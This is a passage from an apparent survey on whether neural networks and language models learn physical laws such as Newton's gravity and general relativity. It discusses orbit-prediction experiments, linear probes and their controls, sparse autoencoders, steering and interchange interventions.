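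Liu and colleagues first looked for the cause of the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout recovered the coordinates from the trained network's tokens with an R² of only about 0.86. In this readout, a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clumps. They argue that a network without accurate positions can't work out distances, let alone forces. But the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had accurate positions in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could store them in a way a linear readout misses.

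They solved this by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary continuous numbers. But with continuous coordinates, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors.

They then varied how many past positions the network could use as context, and looked in its activations for both the force on the planet and the size, shape and direction of the planet's elliptical orbit.

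| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. The difference between them gives the planet's velocity, and the current position gives the force and therefore the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

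Before Newton's theory of gravity, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A network given 100 past positions can likewise work out which ellipse fits them and continue along it without calculating a force.

The network with the long context therefore had a nearly perfect version of Kepler's theory. A few connected quantities described every orbit in the data, and this network made better predictions than the one with the short context because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who looked only for the force would have found an R² of about 0.9 and might have mistakenly reported that the network had an imperfect version of Newton's theory.

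Kepler's ellipses describe one planet orbiting one star, while Newton's law also covers tides, cannonballs and systems with two stars. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the force law could handle situations very different from its training data.

General relativity has a similar rival. A network could represent Mercury's orbit as an ellipse that turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century. This rule would predict Mercury's position correctly but contains nothing about light or clocks. A tester should include rules like this among the rivals.

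Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, found that small design choices also matter when a network has to learn a rule from examples without fine-tuning. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells that change according to the colours of their neighbours. Guo and Liu gave the network eight frames produced by a rule that was not in its training data, and it had to predict the next eight. A small transformer predicted every cell correctly in 25.8% of attempts. When each token also included the cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame, this rose to 99.9%. A failure to learn a law from examples may therefore come from how the network receives information.

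The study also shows that a lenient score can hide failure. Another type of network predicted 96.3% of the cells correctly but got all eight frames right in only 18.9% of its attempts.

### When the input nearly fixes the force

An R² of 0.999 for the force sounds decisive, but Liu and colleagues used a star of constant mass, so the planet's acceleration depended only on its position. The equation for the next position can also be rearranged:

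acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

The acceleration is thus roughly a linear function of three positions. If a layer of the network contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear readout can extract the force in each direction, regardless of how the network made its prediction. The approximation gets worse when the planet passes close to the star.

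The magnitude of the force is not a linear function of the positions, so this argument does not cover it. But a wide layer computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a linear readout may be able to combine them into 1/r² by luck. Comparing the R² with that of an untrained network of the same shape would show how much of it comes from luck.

The difference between the two contexts is harder to attribute to the input alone. A network that sees 100 positions also sees the last two, so its input determines the force just as well as the shorter input does. Yet the force was harder to read from its activations, and the ellipse was easier to read. Training must have led the two networks to organise the same information differently. Interventions are needed to test whether the networks use these quantities to make their predictions.

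### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit network did encode the force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment and compared several ways to recover the force on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
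|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the network, with its weights left unchanged | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Information about the planet's speed and distance weakened there, while information about mass remained. In the fine-tuning data that Internò and colleagues reconstructed, every star had the same mass. They think such narrow data let the network reduce its errors with shortcuts and lose information about quantities it no longer used.

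This may explain the poor force predictions in our solar system, which has only one star. It is a less convincing explanation for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the stars in that experiment had masses of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

The result from the unchanged network also falls short of Newton's law, and the network seems to have encoded a rough version of the force. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues count as only partly capturing the force. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered contains 1/r², but the star's mass appears in a separate leftover term instead of multiplying 1/r².

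Fine-tuning can also produce a false success. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova that none of them had learned to predict well. As expected, a linear readout of the gas's internal energy failed, with an average error of about 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, so the fine-tuning must have taught the network most of what it needed to estimate the energy.

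These findings do not refute Vafa and colleagues' claim, because their test measures how a network learns. A network that loses its information about the force when it learns a related task does not have an inductive bias towards Newton's law under that kind of training. But it may still have represented the force beforehand, so a failed adaptation test is not good evidence that a representation is absent. It is also unclear whether gentler fine-tuning would give a different result, since the transformer's scores in Othello were similar after 10 steps (0.78 for R-IB and 0.59 for D-IB) and after 500 (0.71 and 0.63).

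Some evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow topic adds a constant shift to a model's activations. Removing this shift made two of the models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 8B, better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that they had overfitted to the topic. The result for Gemma 3 was unclear.

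A network can also keep its representation and still fail to adapt, depending on the examples it learns from. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, without giving it their coordinates, and a world map formed in its activations. Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, mixing in the original data so that it would not forget the rest. When the network learned the new cities from questions about angles, it could answer other kinds of question about them, but when the same network learned them from questions about distances, it could answer only distance questions.

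### The choice of state variables

R-IB and D-IB also depend on how the researcher describes the state, but only because the description determines which inputs have the same state. For a planet orbiting a star of known mass, the position and velocity determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and vice versa. Newton's and Kepler's descriptions therefore sort the inputs into the same states, so the two metrics can't distinguish a Newtonian network from a Keplerian one. Vafa and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the metrics don't penalize a network for using an equivalent description.

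The orbit experiment did not have this advantage. The outputs were linear functions of masses, positions and velocities, and a linear function of position and velocity is usually a nonlinear function of an ellipse's length and width. A network that represented orbits as ellipses could have all the information about the state but still fill in the missing outputs differently from the oracle. Its low score would show that it does not extrapolate in Newton's variables, but it could still have a world model.

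For general relativity, a tester could make the same mistake by testing only for curvature when the network uses something closer to torsion. One solution is to build an oracle for each plausible set of variables and see which oracle's predictions are closest to the model's. Even then, the model could be using variables that nobody thought of. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to name a world model in advance is a limitation of their test.

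### What orbit networks show about language models

The orbit experiments show that a network can predict data extremely well without learning the law that produced it. But those networks were trained on coordinates, with no text about force, whereas a language model's training data includes Newton's law and Einstein's equations many times over. The experiments therefore don't show that a model trained on physics textbooks has failed to learn those laws.

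Liu and colleagues' method does not work for language models either. They got Newton's law from the network by restricting it to the last two positions, which are all Newton's mechanics needs, but a language model restricted to the last two tokens would be useless.

The problem with bins is more likely to carry over. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may affect any training that uses tokens, and language models also split numbers into tokens that start out unrelated. A language model could therefore represent the laws of gravity well but the numbers in a prompt poorly. A test that relies on long lists of coordinates would mostly measure how well the model represents numbers.

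Language models might also have an advantage over networks trained only on orbits, because physics texts cover light and clocks as well, which could lead the models to connect the three. Park found that networks trained on two or three kinds of question about the cities developed more similar internal maps than networks trained on one, even when the networks being compared shared no kind of question. Fu and colleagues similarly found that adding physical systems made their networks more alike. Nobody has shown that varied training is enough to produce a representation of general relativity.

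### An adaptation test for general relativity

In an equivalent test for general relativity, the inputs could be descriptions of imaginary solar systems, and the state could be γ, the amount of curvature that a unit of mass produces. Two descriptions would have the same state if they implied the same γ, even if one was about starlight and the other about Mercury. The tester would give each value of γ an arbitrary label, show the model labelled examples about light, and ask it to label descriptions of orbits.

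The formulas for the deflection of light and Mercury's extra advance provide the numbers. In this example, the label is "red" for γ = 0.8 and "blue" for γ = 1.2:

| Description | γ | Label | Shown to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light grazing the Sun bends by 1.58 arcseconds | 0.8 | red | Yes |
| Light grazing the Sun bends by 1.93 arcseconds | 1.2 | blue | Yes |
| Mercury's extra advance is 51.6 arcseconds a century, and β = 0 | 0.8 | red | No |
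| Mercury's extra advance is 34.4 arcseconds a century, and β = 2 | 1.2 | blue | No |

With these values of β, a model can't label the orbits correctly just by comparing each number with the real one. In the examples about light, "blue" goes with a deflection larger than the real 1.75 arcseconds. A model that applied the same rule to Mercury would label 51.6 "blue", because the real advance is 43, and would get both orbits wrong. A full test would use more values of γ and new random labels in each round, so that only γ connects the examples about light to the questions about orbits.

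Guo and Liu built a similar gap into the hardest level of their test. They deliberately left a situation out of the eight frames, so the network had to infer its outcome from a related situation, using a relation that held for every rule in the family. In a test on gravity, the model would have to use the theory itself as that relation.

The tester also needs several oracles, one that receives γ directly and others that follow rival hypotheses, such as comparing each number with its familiar value or grouping descriptions by their wording. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to choose among these oracles without fine-tuning. It gives Qwen-3 models a few examples of a function in the prompt and compares their predictions with those of Gaussian processes, statistical learners that each assume a particular kind of function. It treats the assumption that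 makes a model's predictions most probable as an approximation of that model's inductive bias. The tester could replace these assumptions with theories of gravity and calculate which theory makes the model's labels most probable.

Giving the examples in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, which avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do. As in the behavioural tests, the tester should run each round in a new session and ask the model for the label without having it write out steps. If the weights are available, the tester can repeat the test with fine-tuning and check whether the model still answers ordinary physics questions as well as it did before.

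A model that had memorised both formulas might still pass. A stricter version would use the labels for different rates at which the curvature of space weakens with distance, as in the earlier example that the published formulas do not cover.

If a model fails, the tester should ask it in a separate session to calculate γ for each description. If the answers are wrong, the problem may be arithmetic. If they are right, the model can apply the theory when asked, but doesn't use γ to connect light with orbits when it learns something new.

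## Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to recover a target variable, such as γ, from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The adaptation tests, by contrast, use only the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues used probes to find the force and the ellipse in their orbit networks.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure formally and shows that a probe's score depends on the model, the layer, the type of probe and the dataset. For γ, the steps would be:

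1. Write several thousand gravity problems and calculate γ for each.
2. Run the model on every problem and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the problem.
3. On most of the problems, fit a linear map from the activations to γ. The map multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.
4. Use the map to predict γ for the remaining problems, and compare the predictions with the true values.

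A layer of a large model has thousands of activations, so a map with that many weights can fit its training problems by luck. Researchers often use ridge regression to limit this. It chooses the weights that minimise

sum of (true γ − predicted γ)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

The second term penalises large weights, and the researcher picks λ by testing several values on the training problems.

### Scoring a probe with R²

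The usual score for a numerical target is R², which compares the probe's errors with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose four held-out problems have an average γ of 1.0:

| True γ | Probe's prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
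| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 0.02 | 0.40 |

R² is 1 − 0.02/0.40, or 0.95. A perfect probe would score 1, guessing 1.0 every time would score 0, and a probe with larger errors than that constant guess would score below 0.

R² also depends on how widely the true values vary. If they had been 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, errors of the same size would have given an R² of 0. A tester should therefore report the range of γ and the average error along with R².

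### A map of the world inside a language model

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). They gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² was 0.911 on held-out places. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did only slightly better, with an R² of 0.926.

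The probes also recovered the years in which historical figures died (0.835) and the dates of news headlines (0.746). They did much worse on places within New York City (0.359), which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of those places are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the positions might come from the probe instead of the model. Suppose the model had a separate feature for each country, active only for places in that country. The probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and longitude, which would put every place at the centre of its country even though the model represented only which country the place was in.

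To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents positions, because features for groups of places other than countries could produce the same pattern.

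A probe for γ could go wrong in the same way. If the problems used only γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the model might have one feature for Einstein's theory and another for Brans–Dicke gravity, and the probe could output the right number for each. The tester should use many values of γ and leave out a range, such as 0.7 to 0.9, when training the probe.

Li and colleagues also object to the map because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so the network may not have had to learn one. Gurnee and Tegmark reply, in effect, that earlier studies recovered positions from word statistics for only a few hundred well-known cities with fairly weak correlations. This suggests that word counts would not reach 0.911, but running both methods on the same places would be more convincing.

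### When the probe learns the task

A probe might also score well because it learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang measured this for parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained a probe to predict these tags. They reasoned that a network could not have learned random tags from its training text, so the probe must have memorised them.

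They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for ELMo, a language network from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe learns random tags almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the grammatical tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe's score is better evidence, though even that probe memorised most of the random tags.

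*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether memorising random tags depends only on the probe. Activations that make each word easy to identify help any probe memorise tags, so low selectivity can come partly from the network.

Belinkov points out that random tags also work better for words than for whole problems. If a tester gave each gravity problem its own random γ, no probe could predict those values for new problems, so every probe would appear selective. The tester has to assign the random values to something that recurs across problems, such as the wording.

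*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another computation. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by identifying the step alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same step. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

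For gravity, the tester could shuffle the values of γ among problems that share a template. A probe that does as well on the shuffled values as on the real ones is reading the template. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clear pass on this kind of test in small networks that track whether a count is odd or even. Probes were right at least 99.97% of the time with real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones.

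### When the prompt already contains the answer

Suppose each prompt states a star's mass M, a ray's distance d and the deflection δ. The formula for the deflection rearranges to

1 + γ = δc²d/(2GM)

and taking logarithms gives

log(1 + γ) = log δ + log d − log M + a constant

A linear probe could therefore recover log(1 + γ) from the logarithms of the stated numbers, just as it could recover the ratio 2GM/(c²r) in the earlier example. If γ varies only a little, the probe can recover γ itself almost as well.

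The basic control is to train the same kind of probe on the stated numbers and their logarithms, and on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture. The second comparison is needed because Belinkov reports that probes can decode a lot of information even from randomised networks.

Subtracting the control's score from the real one can be misleading. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead compares a probe given both the input and the activations with one given only the input. Suppose, as a made-up example, that R² is 0.80 from the stated numbers without their logarithms, 0.75 from the activations, and 0.95 from both together. Subtracting the control's score gives −0.05, which wrongly suggests that the activations add nothing. Conditional probing gives 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, because the activations contain something that a linear map cannot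 extract from the stated numbers. If the tester adds the logarithms to the input, the input alone gives log(1 + γ) exactly, so the activations cannot improve on it.

### Changing what the commands mean

Another way to separate the network's contribution from the probe's is to change what the probe has to find. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a network on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of starting and finishing grids, but never the grids in between. After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

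Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step of a program. They worried that the network might store only the list of commands and that the probe might compute where the robot was from that list. Random labels cannot test this, because they break the connection between the commands and the robot's movements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes the target, but a probe that computed the target from a stored list of commands could be highly selective too.

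They therefore kept the same activations but changed the meanings of the commands. In one version, "turn left" meant "turn right" and vice versa. They recalculated the robot's path and trained a new probe to read it. If the activations contained only the list of commands, the new probe should have done as well as the original.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
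|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Each score combines the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles. Jin and Rinard conclude that the network encodes the robot's actual states. They say the drops after the left–right swap were small because, without obstacles, the new path is a mirror image of the old one, so a probe can easily convert between them.

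The larger drops are harder to interpret. Two of the original commands only put down or pick up markers, but after the reassignment all five turn or move the robot. The new paths may be harder to work out from a list of commands, which could explain part of the drops. Swapping left and right doesn't have this problem. It lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 points but the most flexible probe's by only 1.7.

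Rinard says the experiments were not designed to show whether the network uses these states to solve the task (MIT News, *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*).

A tester could adapt this control to gravity by imagining a law under which light bends more as its distance from the star increases. The same stated numbers would then give a different value, γ′:

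log(1 + γ′) = log δ − log d − log M + a constant

If the activations held only the logarithms of the stated numbers, a linear probe should recover log(1 + γ) and log(1 + γ′) with about the same average error. A much smaller error for the real γ would suggest that the network had calculated it. Equal errors would be weak evidence either way, because the network could store γ alongside accurate copies of the stated numbers.

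### When the probe reads the subject

A probe can also succeed by recognising the subject of a passage. For example, if most of the problems with γ = 1 mention Einstein, the probe could detect his name. To prevent this, the tester should leave whole phenomena and vocabularies out of the probe's training data.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to study whether language models distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. It used sentences in four categories. For example, chilling a drink with ice is normal, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with yesterday is nonsensical.

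For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted one sentence's activations at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the network's activations. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activations were farther along that direction.

They found the directions using a dataset whose impossible events broke physical laws, such as baking a cake in a freezer, and tested them on other datasets. In one of these, some events were impossible for biological reasons, such as being born with wings. Another included pairs of sentences made of the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A method that only looked for particular words could not tell these sentences apart.

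In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions classified sentences at least as well as the probabilities that the models assigned to them. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* reports an accuracy of about 85% for telling improbable events from impossible ones. The directions also helped predict human judgments. For example, 5% of people said that someone could clean a cloud. A predictor based on the directions in Gemma-2-9B estimated 9%, while one based on the model's sentence probabilities estimated 57%.

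In Brown University's account, Lepori says that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". They may have, but a model could also sort these events using many separate facts about fire, freezers and wings. Lepori and colleagues say that a world model must represent the principles that govern the world as well as its states. A direction for impossibility would also distinguish poorly between Newton's theory and Einstein's, because most events that are impossible under one are impossible under the other.

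For γ, the tester could train the probe only on problems about light and test it only on problems about orbits, with different wording. This also deals with the logarithms, because γ in the orbit problems depends on the planet's extra advance and on β, so a probe that had learned to combine a deflection, a distance and a mass could not recover γ that way. If the probe still recovered γ, the network probably represents γ the same way for both phenomena. The values of β should vary, for the same reason as in the test with red and blue labels.

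### Searching many layers

A researcher who tests 20 token positions at each of 80 layers trains 1,600 probes. If each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 16 will pass even if the network doesn't represent γ.

Lepori and colleagues chose the layer for each pair of categories using only the first dataset, then tested that layer on the others. They also ran the same search with random directions, which did worse. For γ, the tester could shuffle the true values within each template, repeat the whole search and record the best R². Doing this a few hundred times would show how high an R² the search can produce by chance. The best R² with the unshuffled values should be higher than nearly all of the R²s from the shuffled runs.

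The same problem arises on a larger scale with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features without choosing a target variable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few features from a large set. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents.

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to Walrus, a 1.3-billion-weight network that predicts fluid motion. Walrus is not a language model, but physicists know the equations behind its training data, so they know what to look for. The autoencoder expanded 2,816 activations in one layer into 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

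In a simulation of fluid layers sliding past each other, the activity of one feature rose and fell with enstrophy, which measures how strongly a fluid is swirling, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Shuffling the enstrophy values in time gave correlations below 0.30 in 99% of cases. However, about 10% of all the features, more than 2,000 of them, also had correlations above 0.30 with the unshuffled values, so exceeding that threshold did not set this feature apart.

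A likely reason is that enstrophy in this kind of flow tends to fall over time, so any feature that fades during the simulation will correlate with it. Shuffling the time steps removes that trend, so the threshold of 0.30 is too easy to pass. The features also looked less physical on closer inspection, as some responded to similar regions in two simulations early on, but the resemblance later disappeared. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cannot tell whether this comes from Walrus or from their methods, and they recommend caution about claims that such a network has learned physics.

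### Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria

Li and colleagues organise many of these controls into a set of conditions for a world model:

| Condition | Requirement | What it would mean for γ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A readout from a class of simple functions, fixed in advance, recovers the state | A linear probe recovers γ |
| Learned | An equally simple function of the input does not | A probe on the stated numbers fails |
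| Emergent | An equally simple function of the output does not | The tester cannot get γ directly from the model's answer |
| Causal | The state determines some aspect of the output | Changing γ inside the network changes the predicted bending |

The condition on the output is easy to overlook. If every problem asks for the deflection of light grazing the Sun, a probe at the last token might be reading the answer the model is about to give. Varying the star and the distance also helps prevent this.

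Li and colleagues also allow for local world models, which work for only some inputs. They think these may be the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose language model. For example, a representation of γ that worked in problems about the solar system but not in stories would be local.

These criteria cover only the state of the world and leave actions and their effects to future work. A network could therefore meet all of them for the star's mass, the ray's distance and γ without containing the law that connects the three.

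### A topic is not a theory

This gap matters most for the kind of feature discussed earlier, which responds to any mention of Einstein or curved spacetime. Such a feature represents a topic rather than the relations among quantities that make up a theory.

The sentences "Mass curves space exactly as much as Einstein said" and "Mass curves space half as much as Einstein said" have the same topic, so the feature should be about equally active for both. But they imply different amounts of light bending and different orbits for Mercury. The puzzle about threads of glow is also a gravity problem, but it contains none of the usual words, so the feature might not respond to it.

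Probes should therefore target quantities that the theory connects:

| Target | Where it should appear | What a probe might read instead |
|---|---|---|
| γ, the curvature of space per unit of mass | Problems about light, radar and orbits | The name of a theory |
| GM/(c²r), the strength of gravity at a given point | All three, and problems about clocks | The mass and distance copied from the prompt |
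| The share of the bending that comes from curved space, γ/(1 + γ) | Problems about light | A memorised "half" from textbooks |
| The rate at which the curvature of space weakens with distance | Problems with a changed metric | An exponent copied from the prompt |
| The time that a particular clock shows between two events | Problems about clocks and orbits | The time coordinate stated in the prompt |

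The clock time does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The share of light bending due to spatial curvature helps distinguish the theories because it is one half in general relativity and one third in Brans–Dicke gravity with γ = 0.5.

Comparing the errors of several probes might reveal a relation between quantities, which a probe for one quantity cannot do. Suppose a problem implies that γ is 0.6, so light grazing the Sun should bend by 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.40 arcseconds, but the probe for γ reads 0.8. If a separate probe for the deflection reads 1.58, which is the right value for γ = 0.8, the two wrong values still fit the law. The tester trained each probe to give the correct value, so the training gave no incentive for their errors to match. Many such matches would suggest that the network computes one quantity from the other, or both from a common source.

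Matching errors would still not establish a shared theory. The network might encode one number from the prompt incorrectly and then use it in two memorised formulas. Probes also can't rule out that the network computes γ but never uses it in its answer.

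## Changing activations to see whether the theory is used

A researcher can test whether a network uses γ by changing the activations that carry it and measuring the effect on the answer. The researcher can remove a direction from the activations, add one, or replace the value along a direction with the value from another input.

### Removing a direction

Suppose a probe has found a direction u, of length 1, along which the activations h vary with γ. The dot product u·h measures how far the activations extend along it. The researcher subtracts that part and lets the remaining layers run:

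h_new = h − (u·h)u

Worse answers about light would be only weak evidence that the network used γ, because removing almost anything does some damage. The researcher therefore needs a comparison. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were active both when a language model answered a question directly and when it reasoned in writing first. Removing these shared features made the model's answer less probable. Removing the same number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect, even when the total change to the activations was equally large.

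The same study shows why finding a feature is not enough to show that the model uses it. When the two ways of answering shared more features than in the median case, removing those features had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A network can also use a direction and still answer correctly without it, because it holds the same information elsewhere. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word. Deletion significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, feature set and layer. But with features from one family of sparse autoencoders, the word's rank returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96–98% of the time. The same model could not replace features from another family as easily. So whether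 γ looks necessary could depend on the tool used to divide the activations into features.

The researcher must also calculate γ from the physics of each problem, not from the model's answer. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) took this precaution with small networks trained to satisfy equations for heat, waves and shocks. They calculated physical quantities from independent solutions of the equations, because the output of these networks is a linear function of their last layer of activations. Any quantity computed from the output would therefore correlate with those activations, whatever the network had learned. Removing the features that best matched a physical quantity changed the output in a smaller region than removing directions found by standard statistical methods did.

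### Adding a direction

Steering means adding a direction to the activations. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over inputs that have some property, average them over inputs that lack it, and subtract:

Δ = average with the property − average without it

h_new = h + αΔ

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Walrus, the fluid network in which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald later found features that looked less physical on closer inspection. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for smooth flows from those for flows with vortices. Subtracting this direction during a simulation suppressed its vortices. But Walrus predicts the change from one moment to the next, so an edit that set those changes to zero could have had the same effect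 by freezing the smooth starting state. They therefore also added the direction to a smooth flow, and vortices appeared.

They found a similar direction for diffusion that blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and one for speed that made a vortex form earlier or later. The vortex direction also worked in other systems. In a simulated gas, it added rotation along shock fronts, where one would expect vortices. In a simulated chemical reaction, where a fluid vortex has no meaning, it turned moving spots into spirals.

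Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation. The spirals are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with a direction that encodes only a shape and no physics. Some results count against a physical interpretation. In one test, subtracting the vortex direction turned the pressure pattern upside down, although weaker vortices should have flattened it. When the starting flow was far from forming a vortex, steering strongly enough to produce one distorted the velocity and pressure fields. Fear and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the steered flows are physically possible.

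The corresponding mistake with gravity would be to average the activations from passages about Einstein, subtract the average from passages about Newton, and add the difference to the activations on a problem about starlight. The answer might rise from 0.88 to 1.75 arcseconds only because the model associates 1.75 with Einstein's name. A direction for γ should also produce values that no textbook gives, such as 1.40 arcseconds at γ = 0.6.

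### Swapping in a value from another input

An interchange intervention avoids the need to choose a strength. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a donor, and gives the base the donor's value along u:

h_new = h_base + (u·h_donor − u·h_base)u

Everything perpendicular to u stays the same. In a made-up network with only two activations, let u = (0.6, 0.8) carry γ, and let the perpendicular direction v = (−0.8, 0.6) carry the ray's distance from the Sun's centre. A value of −1 along v means the ray grazes the Sun, and 1 means it passes twice as far from the centre.

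| Input | Activations | Value along u | Value along v | Correct deflection (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: γ = 1, grazing ray | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | −1 | 1.75 |
| Donor: γ = 0.5, ray twice as far out | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Base after the swap | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | −1 | 1.31 |

The donor's value along u is 0.5 lower than the base's, so the researcher adds −0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.3, −0.4) to (1.4, 0.2) and gets (1.1, −0.2). These activations represent a grazing ray in a world with γ = 0.5, a case that was in neither prompt. If the network uses γ, it should now output 1.31. If it still outputs 1.75, the later layers do not use the value along u. An output of 0.66 would suggest that the swap transferred the donor's final answer rather than its γ.

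### A pendulum's energy

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, applied this formula to test whether networks use the physical quantities that probes find in them. They trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its current angle and speed of rotation. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. They then swapped the energy between pairs of states. The resulting change in the network's prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the difference in energy between the two states. They concluded that the network represented energy but did not use it.

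Next, Liao and Cao kept the network frozen and trained a new readout on the same activations to predict the largest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends only on the energy. When they repeated the swaps, the readout's output correlated with the donor's energy at +0.97. They infer that whether a network uses a quantity depends on its training objective, not on whether a probe can find the quantity.

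They found the same pattern in Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million weights that other researchers had trained to solve equations such as those for fluid flow. On simulated flows, a probe recovered the kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92. Swapping it hardly affected the network's own prediction (+0.06) but strongly affected a new readout (+0.85).

They also tested whether a model's use of the relevant quantity predicts its accuracy outside the training range. All twelve models encoded the quantity with an R² of 1.00, but some relied on a misleading shortcut in the training data. For each model, Liao and Cao subtracted the correlation for its ordinary prediction from the correlation for the new readout. This gap averaged −0.13 in the shortcut models, whose accuracy outside the training range was 0.14, and +0.66 in the others, whose accuracy was 1.00. Across the twelve models, the gap and the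 accuracy correlated at +0.97.

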